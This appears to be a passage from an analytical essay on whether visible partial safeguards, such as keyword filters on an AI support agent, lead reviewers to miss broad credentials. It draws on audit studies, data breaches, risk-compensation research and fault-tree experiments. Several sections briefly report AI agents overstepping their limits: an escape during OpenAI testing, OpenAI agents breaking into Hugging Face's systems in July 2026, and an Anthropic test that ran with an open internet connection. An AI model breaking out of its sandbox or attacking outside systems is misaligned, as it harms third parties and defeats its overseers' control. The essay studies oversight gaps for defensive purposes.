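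At 98 of the retailers, no request in the chat can retrieve Daniel's address. At the other 2, 5.3% of attacks succeed, which averages about 0.1% across all 100. Without the filters, every attack on those 2 would succeed and the average would be 2%. If the retailers kept the filters but never narrowed the credential, the average would be 5.3%. So the filters are well worth having as a backup, but alone they protect much less than the boundary does.

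### A filter as a warning

A visible filter might also make a reviewer search more. The retailer's list of banned phrases includes "other customers", so somebody there must have worried about one customer obtaining another's data. A reviewer who sees the phrase can ask what else prevents this, and may then find the credential. Without the filter, the reviewer might never have considered the risk.

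Research on safety habits offers some indirect support. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers who chose their own safety target and then also used their turn signals and seat belts more often. They think this happened because the drivers felt they had a choice. By analogy, a company that adds a filter on its own initiative may be more likely to narrow its credentials than one that adds it because a customer asked for it in a questionnaire. Mantzari and colleagues also think one protective behaviour can prompt another, but say nobody yet knows when to expect this.

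However, the extra scrutiny may go to the filter itself. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, against its biological weapons classifiers. It then gave an automated system the same task. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Such testing helps when the danger lies in the text the model writes. But at the retailer, the same effort would improve the phrase list and could leave the credential unchanged.

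### Layers that nobody checks for

People who worry about visible safeguards can accept most of this and still ask whether reviewers look for missing layers. The 1% in the table applies to two filters that exist and work, however broad the credential behind them is. Renaud and Warkentin have doubts about risk compensation, but they also relay a concern that measures adopted because "something must be done" create inertia and discourage people from investigating better ones.

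OpenAI's red teams partly address the fear that visible safeguards reduce scrutiny of missing ones. Testers who attack the whole system may find an unprotected route, though they may also stop at the first one that works.

Anthropic's incidents partly support both sides. The company already combined several safeguards in its public products, yet it relied mainly on one for these tests, so its belief in layered safeguards did not ensure that anyone checked for them. But Anthropic had left its filters off, so a working filter can't have distracted the people responsible. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about the open internet connection until a review of 141,006 test runs, which Anthropic began only after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own.

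## The view that audit formats and incentives are to blame

Anthropic overlooked an open internet connection while its filters were switched off, so people can fail to notice a missing boundary even when no filter distracts them. Those who blame audit formats and incentives think most such oversights happen this way, because auditors check what the form lists and what the client agrees to show.

### Auditing as ritual

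The best-known version of this argument comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability. Organisations responded by making their performance "auditable", or putting it into a form that an outsider can check. The book's subtitle calls the result "rituals of verification". In Power's account, auditors mostly inspect an organisation's own control systems and see little of the work those systems are supposed to control.

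The retailer could go through such a ritual in good faith. The auditor's form has a box for input filtering on the support agent, and the retailer attaches the phrase list and a log of refusals. For the access control box, the retailer attaches its policy that every account gets only the access it needs. The auditor ticks both boxes, although the agent can still read Daniel's address.

Power doesn't think auditing has to work this way. Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, describes how people who have to leave an audit trail become disposed to produce more of it, but adds that auditing "may be value-enhancing". Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents that model as an answer to critics of Power's book. The model is a theory of how organisations behave, not a measurement. It is also compatible with a better audit form, such as one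 that requires a list of every record the agent can read and change. To complete that list, someone at the retailer would have to look up the credential's permissions.

*The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) describes an experiment in which the wording of a rule changed what auditors reported. The 208 participants, all Dutch audit managers and partners, read about a possible fraud discovered late in an audit. Some were required to consult an expert and follow the advice, while for others both were optional. Auditors under the strict rule rated the risk of fraud higher, apparently to justify consulting the expert. So a format can make auditors more cautious as well as less. But these auditors were shown the suspicious item, so the experiment did not test whether they would notice a missing control.

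### Who pays for the search

In the earlier example with invented numbers, searching for a missing boundary took the reviewer 5 units of effort and prevented an expected 7.2 units of harm. That calculation did not account for the fact that the auditor does the work, while the harm would fall on Daniel and the other customers.

Let *f* be the share of the harm that falls on the auditor, for instance through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. The auditor benefits from a search only if 7.2 × *f* is more than 5, so *f* has to be above about 0.69. An auditor who would bear a tenth of the harm gains 0.72 units from a search that costs 5, and won't do it unless somebody pays. The obvious payer is the retailer, but it would be paying for a search that could reveal problems with its own product and delay the launch.

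Seeing the filter does not change this auditor's decision. In the example, it lowered the value of a search from 7.2 to 4.2, which changes the decision only for someone who bears more than 69% of the harm. Anyone who bears less would not search even without seeing the filter.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that audits without clear standards can give false assurance and distract from the harms they are meant to reduce. Writers on AI policy call this "audit-washing". If Goodman and Trehu are right, the audit report itself becomes a visible partial safeguard that the next reviewer may rely on.

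This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. An auditor can make this comparison correctly without learning who else can read the applicants' files or whether the tool predicts job performance.

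### Trust seals on websites

Better data exist on what happens when the audited party pays for the certificate. In the 2000s, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold seals that websites could display to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, looked up the ratings of about half a million of the web's most popular sites from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and scan for spyware. By these ratings, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of sites without it (13,148 of 528,457).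 TRUSTe's sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman explains this by adverse selection, in which the people most eager to make a deal are the ones the other side should least want. For example, people who expect to live long are more likely to buy an annuity, which pays out until death. A dubious website has a lot to gain from a reassuring seal, and if the certifier hardly checks, the site can get one as easily as an honest site can.

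Edelman's figures imply that 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had TRUSTe's seal. A visitor who knew this should have been more suspicious of a site with the seal, just as the reviewer who knows that teams tend to install filters instead of boundaries should be more suspicious on seeing a filter.

TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. It charged member sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. Edelman cites a count of two certificates revoked in ten years. TRUSTe concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints users had sent in since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

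TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared, saying that 12% of applicants don't earn certification and that every certified site has to make changes first. That may well be true, because TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were judging different things. TRUSTe's rules dealt mainly with what a site disclosed about its use of personal data, and didn't restrict spyware or the number of emails a site sent. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of a decent business, so the mismatch would have misled them either way.

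BBBOnLine investigated applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman sees this as a sign that stricter certification works, but three sites are too few to establish that. The difference isn't statistically significant, and among sites with forms or downloads his estimate has the opposite sign. BBBOnLine later closed the privacy programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites joined. The institutional view would lead us to expect this if clients can choose between an easy certifier and a strict one.

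### Target's certificate covered part of the network

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal data on up to 70 million customers. Target's chief financial officer told the Senate that the security firm Trustwave had certified the company as compliant with the payment-card industry's standard on 20 September (Mulligan, 2014, *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy for John J. Mulligan*). The attackers entered the network on 12 November.

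Target had many safeguards to show an assessor, including firewalls, malware detection and data loss prevention tools, but it had no boundary between its cash registers and the rest of its network. Within days of the breach becoming public, Target hired testers from Verizon, whose confidential report KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained. The testers found "no controls limiting their access to any system". In one case, they took over a deli meat scale and used it to communicate with cash registers in a different store.

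The scope of the assessment may explain how such a network passed. Target told investors that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information". The attackers reportedly got in using a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor, probably through a billing system outside that portion. The card standard then in force recommended separating card systems from the rest of the network but didn't require it. A company that hadn't separated them was supposed to have its whole network assessed. Assessing just one portion therefore made sense only if something kept intruders elsewhere in the network from reaching it, and Verizon's testers found nothing that did. It isn't publicly known whether the assessor, Trustwave, checked for such a barrier.

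Phillip Smith, a senior vice president at Trustwave, told a House hearing after the breach that people commonly mistake the card standard for "a catch-all for security", according to an article copied to the BreachExchange mailing list. Target said in government filings that it expected to be found non-compliant after all, as companies that suffer a breach almost always are. If assessors usually change their verdict after a breach, few compliant companies will appear to have been breached, but a certificate is of little use to anyone who has to rely on it beforehand.

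The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and testimony, mostly describes unanswered warnings and doesn't claim that the certificate or the security tools made anyone stop looking. Target's malware detector raised alerts when the attackers installed the software that carried the data out, but the security team didn't respond and hadn't let the detector delete malware automatically. Some of the team had also reportedly voiced concerns about the payment system before the attack. Verizon's testers likewise found that Target scanned comprehensively for vulnerabilities but often fixed them late or not at all.

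These people had noticed problems, so more attentive reviewers might not have helped much. That fits the institutional view, but the Senate staff suggest another possible reason for the unanswered alerts. If the detector went off often, the team may have taken the alerts for false alarms.

Verizon's results also depended heavily on what Target asked it to test. In February 2014, Verizon's testers attacked from the internet and couldn't get into any of the systems they tried. Target had been making repairs by then, but a company that commissioned only this outside test could have shown reviewers excellent results without learning how far an intruder could go once inside. An anonymous KrebsOnSecurity reader described working at firms where staff complained that the testers were useless while senior management was happy with the clean report. This is only an anecdote, but it shows why a client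 might prefer the weaker test.

### Equifax's monitor had stopped inspecting traffic

The credit-reporting company Equifax had a device that decrypted network traffic and inspected it for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate, a file with an expiry date that computers use to set up encrypted connections. Equifax let the certificate expire, and the device passed traffic through uninspected. In 2017, attackers stole personal information about more than 140 million people. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says the certificate had been expired for 19 months, while a Senate investigation said eight months. Equifax installed a new certificate on 29 July and noticed suspicious traffic the same day.

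If a reviewer had asked whether Equifax inspected its traffic, the company could have truthfully said yes and shown them the device, even though the device inspected none of the traffic that mattered. Equifax also had no boundary to stop the attackers from getting from a single web application to dozens of unrelated databases.

Equifax also had an outside certificate. BIIA's *Equifax reported that its customer-required ISO certification from EY CertifyPoint was suspended*, which summarises a MarketWatch story, reports that a subsidiary of Equifax's own auditor, Ernst & Young, had certified the company's processes for updating software and detecting hacks. The attackers got in through a flaw that was still open two months after Equifax told its staff to fix it within 48 hours. Financial auditors rely on such certificates when they assess a client's information systems, so Ernst & Young had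 a possible conflict of interest.

The House committee blames poorly defined responsibilities, outdated systems and neglected maintenance. It doesn't suggest that having the device made people less careful. Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. With that many expired, the more likely explanation is that nobody had both the job of renewing them and the authority to get it done.

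### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment that had no fire detection or suppression system. The aircraft had a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. BAE Systems had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

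Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for some 30 years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance to find the design flaws before the accident.

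Unlike the investigators of Target and Equifax, Haddon-Cave directly blames reassurance for the failure to look, which supports the attention view. But the people who wrote the safety case were reassured mainly by the aircraft's flying record, which isn't a safeguard, and they were reassured before they started writing. Haddon-Cave also blames years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, which he says put budgets and business targets ahead of airworthiness. An adviser who had to report every hazard still open at handover might have exposed the problem, even if everyone assumed the aircraft was safe.

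### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

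OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models and what they did, including one that OpenAI had asked to add. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and how good its own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but not the description of the scope and terms. The investigators took no payment. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

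Some of the limits loosened during the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. To check that this was enough, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages between agents and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message activity. But they couldn't query the main model involved, and they relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, even though copies of that model had joined the attack.

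Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent", but press coverage was less favorable. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stressed that OpenAI had asked the outsiders to examine only a short period. She also noted that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, left out the prompt the company had given the agents.

Both reactions are reasonable. Three people can't examine a whole company in six days, and they answered the narrow questions in far more detail than a broad review could have. OpenAI's report did cover the days before and after the attack, and according to Forlini it makes clear that the company's monitoring was inadequate. But the investigators didn't see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside their scope. Someone who hears that two independent organisations investigated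 the incident could easily assume they also checked OpenAI's safeguards.

The investigators didn't overlook the safeguards. They had earlier published a longer list of questions that such an investigation could cover, so they knew what the agreement excluded. The agreement's scope clearly limited what these capable reviewers examined.

### What would separate incentives from attention

In most real audits, both explanations predict that an auditor who is shown the filter will miss the credential. To tell them apart, someone would have to remove the incentives and see whether reviewers still miss it. The reviewers would need the same pay whatever they find, enough time and access, and the freedom to choose what to inspect. They would also need to work without a form, or all with the same one, since the Dutch auditors' ratings changed with the wording of a rule.

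The table uses invented numbers again to show how many of 100 reviewers would find the retailer's broad credential under each explanation.

| Explanation | Usual terms, no filter | Usual terms, filter on show | Neutral terms, no filter | Neutral terms, filter on show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentives and formats only | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Attention only | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Both | 20 | 18 | 70 | 50 |

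If both explanations are true, researchers studying ordinary paid audits would find 20 against 18 and might conclude that the filter is harmless. Most of those reviewers weren't going to look at the database anyway, so the filter could cut short only a few searches. Its effect would show up only after someone fixed the incentives. A regulator who expanded the scope of audits could then find that reviewers still missed 20 more credentials in every 100 when they could see the filter.

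If only incentives and formats matter, hiding the filter from reviewers would achieve nothing, and a contract requiring the auditor to list everything the agent can reach would help the retailer's customers much more. But incentives can't fully explain why people miss problems. The people who searched for faces in Hollingworth and colleagues' forest photographs had no client to please or audit form to fill in, yet they missed more of the hard faces when there was an easy one to find.

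## Do people take less care when they feel protected?

People may also miss problems because they feel protected and take less care. This effect is called risk compensation, and researchers have argued about it since the 1970s, mostly as it applies to cars.

### Peltzman, Wilde and the size of the offset

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several safety features compulsory in cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for every occupant, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windshield, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. The economist Sam Peltzman studied trends in road deaths to assess the rules' effect. His 1975 article concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). In his account, more deaths among people outside the cars cancelled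 out the benefit to those inside. He argued that drivers took more risks because the rules had made accidents less harmful to them, but he was more cautious on this point, calling the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking" in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975).

The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a broader claim than Peltzman, whose claim was about one set of rules. In Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, as Renaud and Warkentin describe it, each person has a target level of risk that works like a thermostat setting. When a driver puts on a seat belt, the risk falls below that target, and the driver speeds up until it is back where it was. The theory applies to any measure that leaves people's targets unchanged.

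When people take less care because they feel protected, they can offset some or all of a safety measure's benefit. If they behave as before, there is no offset. If the offset is partial, they take more risk but are still safer than they were without the measure. If it is full, as Peltzman reported and Wilde's theory predicts, the benefit disappears. The offset can also exceed 100%, in which case the measure does harm.

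The same lapse in care can have very different results depending on how good the safeguard is. In an earlier example with invented numbers, reviewers fixed the broad credential in 60 of 100 deployments without a filter and in 50 of 100 with one. The table measures harm in exposed deployments, so having no filter scores 40, the number left unfixed.

| Share of leaks the filter stops | Harm if reviewers search as before | Harm if they find ten fewer | Share of the benefit lost |
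| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 28 | 35 | 58% |
| 20% | 32 | 40 | 100% |
| 10% | 36 | 45 | 225% |

A car design that prevents many deaths can make up for a good deal of careless driving, but a keyword filter that stops a tenth of leaks can't make up for much carelessness. That drivers cancel only part of the benefit of safer cars by taking less care therefore isn't very reassuring about filters.

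### Seat belts, helmets and masks

Peltzman's critics first attacked his method. Claiming that safety rules changed nothing requires an estimate of how many people would have died without them, and a model based on past trends can get this badly wrong. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch built a "model" of pedestrian deaths to illustrate how researchers can misuse trends, and Peltzman replied. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that other researchers had found substantially fewer deaths among car occupants. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the rules had also led to more deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car.

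Later estimates of the offset were smaller. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some sign that drivers took more risks, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to far outweigh the effect. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. A full offset looks unlikely for these rules, but it is unclear whether the offset was small or zero.

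Deaths are an indirect measure of how people drive, so other researchers studied the driving itself. Renaud and Warkentin cite two studies of compulsory seat-belt use that found no increase in risky driving. They also describe an experiment by Streff and Geller in which people who had driven without a belt drove faster once they put one on. But when Streff and Geller compared separate groups with and without belts, they found no difference. People seem to have reacted to the change from driving without a belt to driving with one, rather than to the belt itself.

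Most outside reviewers see a deployment once, with the filter already in place, so they are more like the drivers in the separate groups. The retailer's security chief knew the support agent before and after it got a filter, and so is more like the drivers who switched. If the analogy holds, the filter is more likely to make the company's own staff relax than to mislead an outside auditor.

Motorcycle helmet laws show how hard it is to settle this question with accident statistics. Between 1966 and 1969, a number of American states passed laws requiring riders to wear helmets, and after 1977 about half of the states repealed them. John Adams, a defender of risk compensation, noted that deaths rose by a larger percentage in the states that kept their laws. If helmets were the reason, riders took enough extra risk to more than cancel the protection. But the states may have differed in other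 ways, and Adams acknowledged that others had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data.

Mantzari and colleagues found no good evidence that bicycle helmets, or masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, made people careless. Masks resemble reviewing somewhat more than seat belts do, because masks also protect people other than the wearer.

Studies of people at work give the fear more support. Renaud and Warkentin cite a study in which Finnish loggers behaved more carelessly when they wore more protection. The World Economic Forum describes an experiment in which roofers worked at a virtual height of six metres and took 55% more risk when they had full safety gear. If injuries rose in proportion, gear that prevented more than about 35% of them would still leave the roofers with fewer injuries than if they had no gear. But a virtual fall couldn't hurt them, so it's hard to know how much of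 the increase in risk-taking would remain on a real roof.

Wilde's theory has held up less well than the general idea that people sometimes relax when they feel protected, and two critics put it on a par with the belief that the earth is flat. The theory depends on each person's target level of risk being fairly stable, but Renaud and Warkentin point out that people get used to danger. Lion tamers and bomb disposal experts, for instance, learn to work calmly with risks that would terrify other people. The theory is also hard to refute because it doesn't predict how people will restore their target level, which they might do by driving faster, switching to another form of transport or avoiding the activity altogether.

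### Antivirus software and other people's computers

Antivirus software is closer to the retailer's filter, because both check for signs of trouble and miss some of it. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, used a survey of 1,072 people to test a revised version of risk homeostasis, in which new security technology can leave people worse off at first and makes little or no difference in the long run.

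Users of commercial antivirus software were significantly more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. In Jardine's model, this gap shrinks by about 7.03 percentage points with each year of use. Non-users who considered certain email habits riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents, presumably because they were more careful. Antivirus users showed no such pattern, although this difference from non-users was no longer detectable after five years of use.

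Something other than carelessness could explain the difference. People who visit risky websites have more reason to buy protection, and some antivirus users give that as their reason for having it. The software also alerts its users to attacks that other people never notice. Jardine corrected for both problems and the difference remained, but such corrections work only if the survey measured the right things. Selection could also explain why the gap closes. If people who keep getting infected cancel their subscriptions, the remaining long-term users will be those who had fewer incidents.

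Renaud and Warkentin discuss a smaller survey, of 176 people, by Zhang and colleagues. Respondents who thought technical protection was strong had weaker intentions to follow security policies. But the survey measured intentions, not behaviour. How much control people felt they had also mediated the link, so they may have been responding to feeling competent as much as to feeling safe.

Taking less care can also be sensible. In another study that Renaud and Warkentin cite, people were more willing to use their credit cards online because they knew banks would refund fraudulent charges. Similarly, people who know their software updates itself have less reason to update it by hand. Participants in *The impact of variability and prechoice experience on taking safety measures* made fewer manual updates when they knew about automatic ones, but this effect disappeared with experience. Reviewers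 may not get the same chance to learn, because they seldom find out about credentials they missed.

There is less evidence about professionals. *Do Project Managers Compensate for Risk Controls?* (Segin, Schermann and Krcmar, 2009) found modest support for risk compensation in the documented behaviour of IT project managers, and described its results as exploratory. These managers were responsible for their own projects, so the finding applies better to an engineer who leaves the credential broad because there is a filter than to an auditor who arrives later.

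People can also be careless with a system because it belongs to someone else, even if they don't feel protected. Renaud and Warkentin describe a study by Egelman and Schechter in which participants ignored security warnings on a researcher's laptop, explaining that their own devices weren't in danger. This fits the incentives explanation, since an auditor also works on someone else's system and may have equally little at stake.

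### People watching for intruders

The experiment closest to an AI review was about monitoring a computer system for intruders, who often try to stay hidden for a long time. Participants decided when to check for incidents that occurred at random. Each check had a cost, and so did every moment an incident went undetected. Participants could also buy extra security.

Participants monitored less well when security improved. This effect was statistically significant but offset only part of the benefit of the added security. Participants also changed their checking pattern after recent incidents, even though the incidents were random and could not help predict when the next one would occur.

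Checking less often isn't a mistake in itself, because rarer incidents justify fewer checks. The best interval between checks is approximately

√(2 × T × c / d)

where *T* is the average time between incidents, *c* is the cost of a check and *d* is the cost of each second that an incident goes undetected. Someone who checks every *x* seconds pays *c*/*x* per second for the checks. An incident waits *x*/2 seconds on average before the next check, and one occurs every *T* seconds, so the delays cost *d* × *x*/(2*T*) per second. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal.

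The researchers chose the costs so that the intuitive answer, checking as often as incidents occur on average, would be right. If incidents occur every 30 seconds on average, the best plan is to check every 30 seconds. For that to be true, a check must cost as much as 15 seconds of an undetected incident. As an invented example, suppose better security makes incidents four times rarer. In the table, each undetected second costs 1 unit and each check costs 15.

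| Average time between incidents | Time between checks | Cost of checks per minute | Cost of undetected incidents per minute | Total per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 120 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 7.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 120 seconds | 224 seconds | 4 | 56 | 60 |

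The best response to the improvement is to check half as often. Someone who follows the intuitive rule will check only a quarter as often, for a total of 37.5 units, which is worse than the best possible 30 but much better than the original 60. The total doesn't return to 60 until the interval between checks reaches nearly four minutes.

This calculation includes both costs, but customers such as Daniel bear only the second. They are no better off with checks every two minutes than under the original arrangement, because undetected incidents again cost 30 units. The people a safeguard is supposed to protect can therefore lose all of its benefit even when the total benefit is only partly offset.

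Participants in the experiment chose whether to buy the extra security. Earlier research found that people who adopt safety measures voluntarily tend to behave more cautiously, so the lapse in care might have been larger if everyone had been given the security. An outside reviewer doesn't choose the retailer's filter, which is a reason to expect a bigger effect in a review.

Other differences make the result harder to apply. The participants knew that incidents would occur and could keep checking for them, while the retailer's reviewer may get only one chance and has to think to ask about the credential. The extra security in the experiment also reduced losses enough to justify somewhat less checking. The retailer's filter justifies very little reduction in checking because it stops so few of the ways to reach Daniel's record.

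*User detection of threats with different security measures* (Yaakov, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) tested people's judgement rather than how often they checked. Participants could invest in a firewall, an alert system, or insurance, and then had to decide which events were malicious. The security measures raised their scores, but participants didn't adjust their behaviour optimally to the protection they had chosen. That could mean they were too cautious or too careless, so the result is only weak support for risk compensation.

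### The comparison that is still missing

Renaud and Warkentin concluded that no experiment could isolate risk homeostasis in information security while being both realistic and ethical. Researchers can't observe a person's target level of risk, only changes in behaviour, which might have other causes, such as a wish to do what the researchers consider right. Any change might also wear off after a short experiment ends.

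Some of these objections matter much less for reviewers. A reviewer's own data isn't at stake, so researchers can put a credential with broad permissions in a fictitious retailer's system without endangering anyone. They can then count how often reviewers find the credential with and without a visible filter, and they don't need to know whether reviewers adjust their care to keep risk at a constant level.

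*Risk compensation behaviors on cascaded security choices* (Henkenjohann and Trenz, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment on a closely related question, presented as research in progress. It deals with situations in which an organisation makes some security decisions and individuals make others. But it concerns how carefully people use a protected system, not how well they judge whether someone else's system is safe.

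A test on reviewers could also follow the seat-belt experiment and have some reviewers examine the deployment both before and after it gets a filter. If only those reviewers relaxed, companies would have more reason to worry about their own staff, who are more likely to see the system both before and after such a change, than about outside auditors. The researchers should record what each reviewer opened and for how long, since a reviewer who spends less time on the chat window and more on the database has responded sensibly to the filter.

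The test would need about 385 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who find the planted credential. Researchers could use fewer people by giving each one several deployments to review, but anyone who finds a planted credential in one deployment will probably look for it in the next.

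## Do human reviewers overlook what is absent?

Researchers don't seem to have tested yet whether people reviewing an AI deployment are more likely to overlook missing controls when they can see partial safeguards. But since the 1970s psychologists have studied how well people notice gaps in a list. Other researchers have tested auditors with checklists, radiologists who had just found one abnormality and, in 2026, people working with a hijacked AI agent.

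### A fault tree with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with the failure at the top and its causes below it in branches that split into more specific causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate risks they can't learn about from experience, such as the risk of a nuclear accident. If nobody notices a missing branch, the estimate can be badly wrong.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the same researchers had published in 1978. They gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. One group of 93 saw the full tree, while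 groups of 29 and 26 saw trees with three of the named branches removed. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities.

The students with the full tree put 39 of every 100 failures under the starting system, ignition and mischief, and another 7.8 under "other". A group that didn't see those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 under "other", but they put 14.

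| Who judged the tree | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people answered | Share of the missing failures they moved to "other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 | 41% |

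People attributed most of the failures from the omitted branches to the branches that remained. Among the students, for example, the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely overall to fail to start.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. The last column suggests they did noticeably better than the students, but only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so it is hard to say how much better. Dubé-Rioux and Russo's *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988) reports the same kind of error among hospitality managers, who judged a fault tree about restaurants.

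The retailer's risk register could mislead people in the same way. Suppose it lists banned phrases, wrong answers, leaked gift-card numbers and "other". A reviewer would probably think too little about "other", which would include the broad credential. But the people in these experiments were estimating how common various causes were, and nobody had asked them to look for gaps. They also saw a list of causes, not a safeguard. The filter could have this effect only if it shapes the list of risks the reviewer has in mind.

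### Why the missing branches stay out of mind

Russo and Kolzow tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994). The first is availability. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and "ignition system" brings up more examples than "all other problems." The second is ambiguity. People may put a cause from a removed branch under one that remains, for instance by counting a bad starter switch as a battery problem. The third is that people may find the tree credible and assume that whoever drew it included everything important.

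To separate these, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was and observed how people came up with causes and sorted them into branches. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity can add to it.

The credibility explanation resembles the inference that a team careful enough to add a filter has probably limited the credential too. Under the availability explanation, a reviewer reads the list of banned phrases, thinks of ways to get around it, and may never think of the database, whatever their opinion of the team. If availability matters most, warning reviewers not to trust the team won't help much.

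In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen propose that people start by giving every category on the page an equal share and then don't adjust enough. Someone who made no adjustment would give each of the full tree's seven branches a seventh, so the three removed branches and "other" would total 57%. On the shortened tree, "other" would be one of four branches and get 25%. This habit alone could lower the figure by at most 32 percentage points. The students' figures were 33 and 38 points too low, even though their answers were far from equal, so something else probably contributed. However, the groups were small and the estimates are rough.

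*Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication of related work, supports the claim that the categories on offer affect people's estimates, but found that the effect depends on context more than expected. If reviewers divide their time the way participants divided probability, the layout of an audit form matters. A reviewer with an hour and a form that lists the filter, the disclaimer, the monitor and "other controls" might spend 15 minutes on each, which leaves only 15 minutes for everything the form's author forgot.

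Expertise reduces the error but doesn't remove it. In Ofir's *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches. Fox and Clemen also found less bias among people with more knowledge, but even top experts in decision analysis showed some.

Ofir also found that people who came up with more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who came up with fewer. Thinking of many reasons was hard, and they seem to have taken this as a sign that few were left. This mostly affected people with less knowledge, while those with more relied on the reasons they had recalled. Asking an inexperienced reviewer for a long list of further risks could therefore lead them to think that few remain.

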